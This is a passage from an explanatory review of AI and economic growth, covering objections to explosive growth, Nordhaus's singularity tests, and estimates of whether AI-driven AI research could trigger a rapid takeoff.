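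Korinek and Suh show that any input in fixed supply eventually stops growth in their model, though this can happen slowly. If such inputs earn 10% of income and the elasticity of substitution is one, a hundredfold increase in capital reduces the return on each unit by only 37%. A fixed supply of energy limits growth more if energy is a complement to other inputs, as Stern and Kander found in Sweden. With an elasticity of 0.65 and a 10% cost share for energy, a hundredfold increase in everything else would raise output about 25-fold.

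The speed at which companies can build power stations, mines and factories may constrain growth before the ultimate limits do. The fastest growth that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China's, which was sustained at about 10% a year and reached about 15% in the best years. China was adopting technologies that already existed elsewhere. Explosive growth would require twice China's best rate, although AI could help to plan and carry out the construction.

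*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) raises the separate objection that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. Economic activity closely tracks the use of energy and materials, and people tend to respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. The damage could give governments a reason to limit such growth, though this does not show that the growth is impossible.

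### Human services and regulation

People may want humans to do some jobs even when machines can do them better. Computers have long beaten the best chess players, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples.

Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on human workers for 5% to 10% of what they now buy, and that the elasticity of substitution between these services and other goods is about 0.7. Output could then still rise a thousandfold or more. With an elasticity of one-third and a share of 25%, output could again rise at most eightfold. Even then, the production of computer chips, energy and weapons could grow explosively while GDP grew more slowly.

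Governments could preserve human jobs by law or restrict AI directly. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that held back would give up enormous wealth and military power. They point out that Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and by the 1840s Parliament had abandoned them. AI would also become harder to monitor as it became cheaper to develop.

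Britain tried to keep a technology from foreigners, which is harder than restricting its use at home. Drug regulation may be a closer comparison, since rules that became stricter after disasters have lasted for decades despite their cost. Regulators in medicine, law and transport could require human approval long after machines can do the work, and wherever that approval is essential it would be a weak link. But a few countries with looser rules might be enough to start rapid growth. Korinek and Suh find that a government could keep wages rising by slowing automation, but that this would sacrifice a little output at first and eventually nearly all the output that full automation would have produced.

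Erdil and Besiroglu think each of these objections is unlikely to be decisive on its own. Taking the objections together, they put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do nearly all work. Davidson gives explosive growth at least a one-in-three chance if such AI arrives and more than 10% overall. The economists in a survey Davidson cites were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. However, the survey showed them growth data only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI.

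### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

If machines were starting to replace workers throughout the economy, several statistics should change before growth reached 30%. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for these changes and concluded that a singularity, a sharp and continuing acceleration in growth, was not near. He thought the crucial question was how readily information technology can substitute for other inputs.

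*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes one of his simulations, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income, so its steady improvement contributes more to growth over time, and growth accelerates even though the pace of invention stays constant. An early version of the study found that four of the model's six predictions pointed in the wrong direction.

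The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has kept three of Nordhaus's tests and added others.

| Nordhaus's test | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Strong |
| Information capital's share rises | Mild to strong, depending on the measure |
| Capital readily replaces labour | Dropped because it is hard to measure |
| Capital grows faster than output | Dropped because automation could have the opposite effect |
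| More productivity growth goes unrecorded | Dropped for lack of regular data |

The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation overall. Of its 12 indicators, two gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Interest rates and electricity generation were somewhat high, but growth in output and total energy use was normal.

The strong readings are weaker evidence than they seem. The lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so an older trend counts as evidence if it merely continues. Capital's share of income, for example, was already rising before today's AI systems existed. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Is Software Eating the World?* that a few leading AI companies can dominate the figures, which may then be a poor guide to whether other businesses are replacing workers.

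Productivity growth may have begun to improve. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). Yet the lab's July update still found no break from recent levels. Output per hour grew by an average of about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 and then slowed, so one good year is weak evidence of a lasting change. A rising capital share would be more persuasive if output growth rose with it for several years, because higher profits at AI companies could raise the share without faster economic growth.

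## When the cheap input does research: takeoff forecasts

A cheaper input to production raises output once, while a cheaper input to invention can raise the growth rate. Machine cognition can help with invention, including research on AI itself. This could lead to takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research, but only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Published estimates disagree on whether this condition holds, and many leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. In mathematics, where research requires little besides thought, AI has already sped up progress greatly.

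If cheap cognition makes factories 10% more productive, output rises by 10% and then grows at its old rate. If cheap cognition instead makes inventors 10% more productive, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.2%. Output is then 2% higher after a decade than it would have been, and 10% higher after 49 years. The gap keeps widening for as long as the faster growth lasts.

Crafts argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, which did little for productivity at first but sped up technological progress in the long run. He thinks AI could start another such revolution by making research more productive. If so, the growth accounts for steam and electricity are a poor guide to this part of AI's effect, because they measure the gains from using a technology, not from inventing with it. But the gains came slowly in Britain, where output per worker was still growing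 by only about 1.15% a year in the mid-nineteenth century.

### The condition for acceleration

Most takeoff forecasts start by assuming that AI can do all the work of AI researchers while the number of chips stays the same. Better algorithms would let those chips run more automated researchers, which would find still better algorithms. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

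The parameter r shows which of these effects is stronger. It is the number of times AI efficiency (useful work per unit of computing) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below one. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and that the research workforce grows in proportion to efficiency.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
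|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

When r is 0.5, researchers must quadruple the total amount of research to double efficiency. The second doubling takes four times as much research as the first, but the workforce is only twice as large, so it takes twice as long.

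When r is 2, doubling efficiency takes only 41% more cumulative research. The second doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the first, and a workforce twice as large finishes it in 71% of the time the first took. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months. Computers have physical limits, so r would have to fall below one before then.

### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in published papers, their proxy for the number of researchers. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9.

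The uncertainty is large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists three 90% intervals, and only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above the threshold of one. The widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Chan and colleagues also calculate what would happen if AI did all the research and r were about 1.4, roughly the average of these estimates. They assume that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, as it has recently, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it is today.

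The data behind these estimates are weak. Counting papers on language models leaves out researchers in other fields whose ideas went into the models. If the number of those researchers grew more slowly than the number of papers, the true r is higher. But AI companies were also buying many more chips during the same period, and some improvements that look like better software may have worked only because of the extra computing power. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

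Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from figures for OpenAI. Each year, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If computing makes up two-thirds of research spending, these figures give an r of about 0.96, very close to the threshold.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that steady progress takes more and more research in fields as different as farming, medicine and computer chips. Keeping up Moore's law required more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* similarly objects to the idea that more researchers will bring more growth, because the economy has already added a great many and American growth stayed at about 2%.

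For the economy as a whole, r seems to be far below one. Jones and Tonetti take values from research of this kind that imply an r of about one-third, so doubling all past research would raise productivity by only 26%.

However, r can be above one even where ideas are getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which implies an r of about five. People did most of that research, and a better chip did not add engineers to the workforce, so chips did not take off. If AI could do the research, better AI would add researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns.

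### Research tasks that still need people

The calculations so far assume that AI can do every research task. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), models a laboratory where AI can do only some of them. The effect on progress depends on what share of the tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how essential the other tasks are. A 1% improvement in AI speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of the research budget, which is Hulten's rule applied to a laboratory. That share shrinks as AI gets better.

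Suppose AI can do half of the tasks for a tenth of what people would cost, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. By his formula, the same budget buys 2.3 times as much progress as it would if spent on people alone. Making AI another hundred times cheaper raises this only to 3.8 times, and the limit is 4. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be 100. Beyond a certain point, the number of tasks AI can do therefore matters much more than how well it does them.

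*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research, with AI taking over more tasks as it improves. In this model, takeoff requires AI to take over tasks quickly, because otherwise the remaining human work limits progress. AI must also become cheaper to run, or laboratories have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Each requirement has its own version of r, and both must be above one.

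Tadepalli's central estimate for cheaper AI is 1.07, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The estimate for AI taking over tasks is 3.45, based on METR's finding that the length of software projects AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the range of lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli counts just under half of this progress towards the 3.45, because the rest came from bigger computers.

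After allowing for uncertainty in the data, Tadepalli found that both requirements held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of takeoff, because the data are too rough and come from the past. The result depends mainly on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. Takeoff occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

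Estimates of this rate vary widely. The part of the fall in AI prices that comes from better software implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which would make r about 1.4. Another estimate, which counts only software improvements that help small and large models equally, gives growth of 9% a year and an r of about 0.1. The lower figure probably leaves out improvements that would still help on today's large computers. But if most software progress has relied on ever bigger computers, it would slow down once the supply of chips stopped growing.

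### Computing for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the need for experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle to takeoff. To find out whether a new algorithm works, researchers usually have to train a model with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its products.

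If the number of chips is fixed, a million new AI researchers must share them. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing takes about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is one, extra AI researchers add only a third as much as they would if the number of chips grew with them. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r by three, which lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, too low for takeoff.

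If the elasticity is below one, the speed-up also has a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, enough to fit a year of progress into 12 days. But if experiments take half of research spending, the same formula implies that progress would only double in speed at an elasticity of 0.5, and speed up by 35% at 0.3.

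Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, computing and researchers are strong complements, and better software alone cannot produce takeoff. If small experiments remain useful, researchers can readily replace computing, and takeoff remains possible.

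Chan and colleagues think the question is open. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might make these predictions better or find improvements that need no experiments. More efficient training does not solve the problem by itself, because it makes experiments and the largest models cheaper by the same proportion.

AI companies can also buy more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, revenue from better AI pays for more computing. Progress would then depend less on software alone, but it would also require new chip factories, power stations and data centres, which take time to build.

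Experiments also take time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that each generation of AI probably takes some minimum time to develop, which would stop progress from accelerating forever. Training a leading model can now take three months or more. If each generation took at least three months and doubled efficiency, efficiency could grow at most 16-fold a year, compared with about sixfold at the recent rate. Developers could exceed this limit by making bigger gains in each generation or by improving models without retraining them from scratch.

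### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether today's AI improves its successors enough for progress to sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They measure capability with an index that combines many tests, and calculate that progress would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

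The actual productivity gain per point has probably been below the threshold. Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, and in 2026 its engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. To meet the threshold, research would have had to become more than nine times as productive over those 16 points.

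The effect seems to be growing, though. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI cannot yet design its own successor without help. METR, which employs Cunningham and another of the study's authors, calls the 15% calculation very loose and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

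If acceleration begins, it may be narrow or brief. AI can easily tell whether a change makes a program run faster, but it has more trouble judging whether a new line of research is promising. Some improvements also run out quickly. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest. Progress could therefore surge in the parts of AI research that are easy to test and then stall until AI gets better at the other parts. Even a sustained surge might do little for the wider economy if the new abilities were useful mainly for writing and testing software.

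### Mathematics, medicine and AI research

Progress in mathematics has already sped up sharply. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months of 2026. A few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

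The results were also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI released on one day in October, and estimates that the computing for each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the cost per result including failures was about $1,000 to $11,000.

Mathematicians rarely need a laboratory, and a computer can check a proof, so once AI became good enough at the thinking, few other obstacles remained. This is strong evidence that cheap cognition can transform a field whose main input is thought, but much weaker evidence about r, because most theorems do not make AI better at proving the next one. The AI systems improved because companies kept investing in research and computing.

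*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. A new drug would still need years of trials.

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how much it depends on experiments. It needs no patients, and because its materials are digital, AI can try out many changes quickly and score the results. But computing for experiments takes a large part of the budget, and some ideas can be tested only by training a large model for months. The mathematical results make it more likely that AI can supply the thinking that AI research needs, but they are weak evidence of how far that thinking can replace computing power.

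Ho and Whitfill propose that AI companies test this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. If teams with few chips but plenty of AI researchers kept up with the others, computing would be a weaker limit on takeoff than the pessimistic estimates suggest. If they fell far behind, adding AI researchers would achieve little without more chips.
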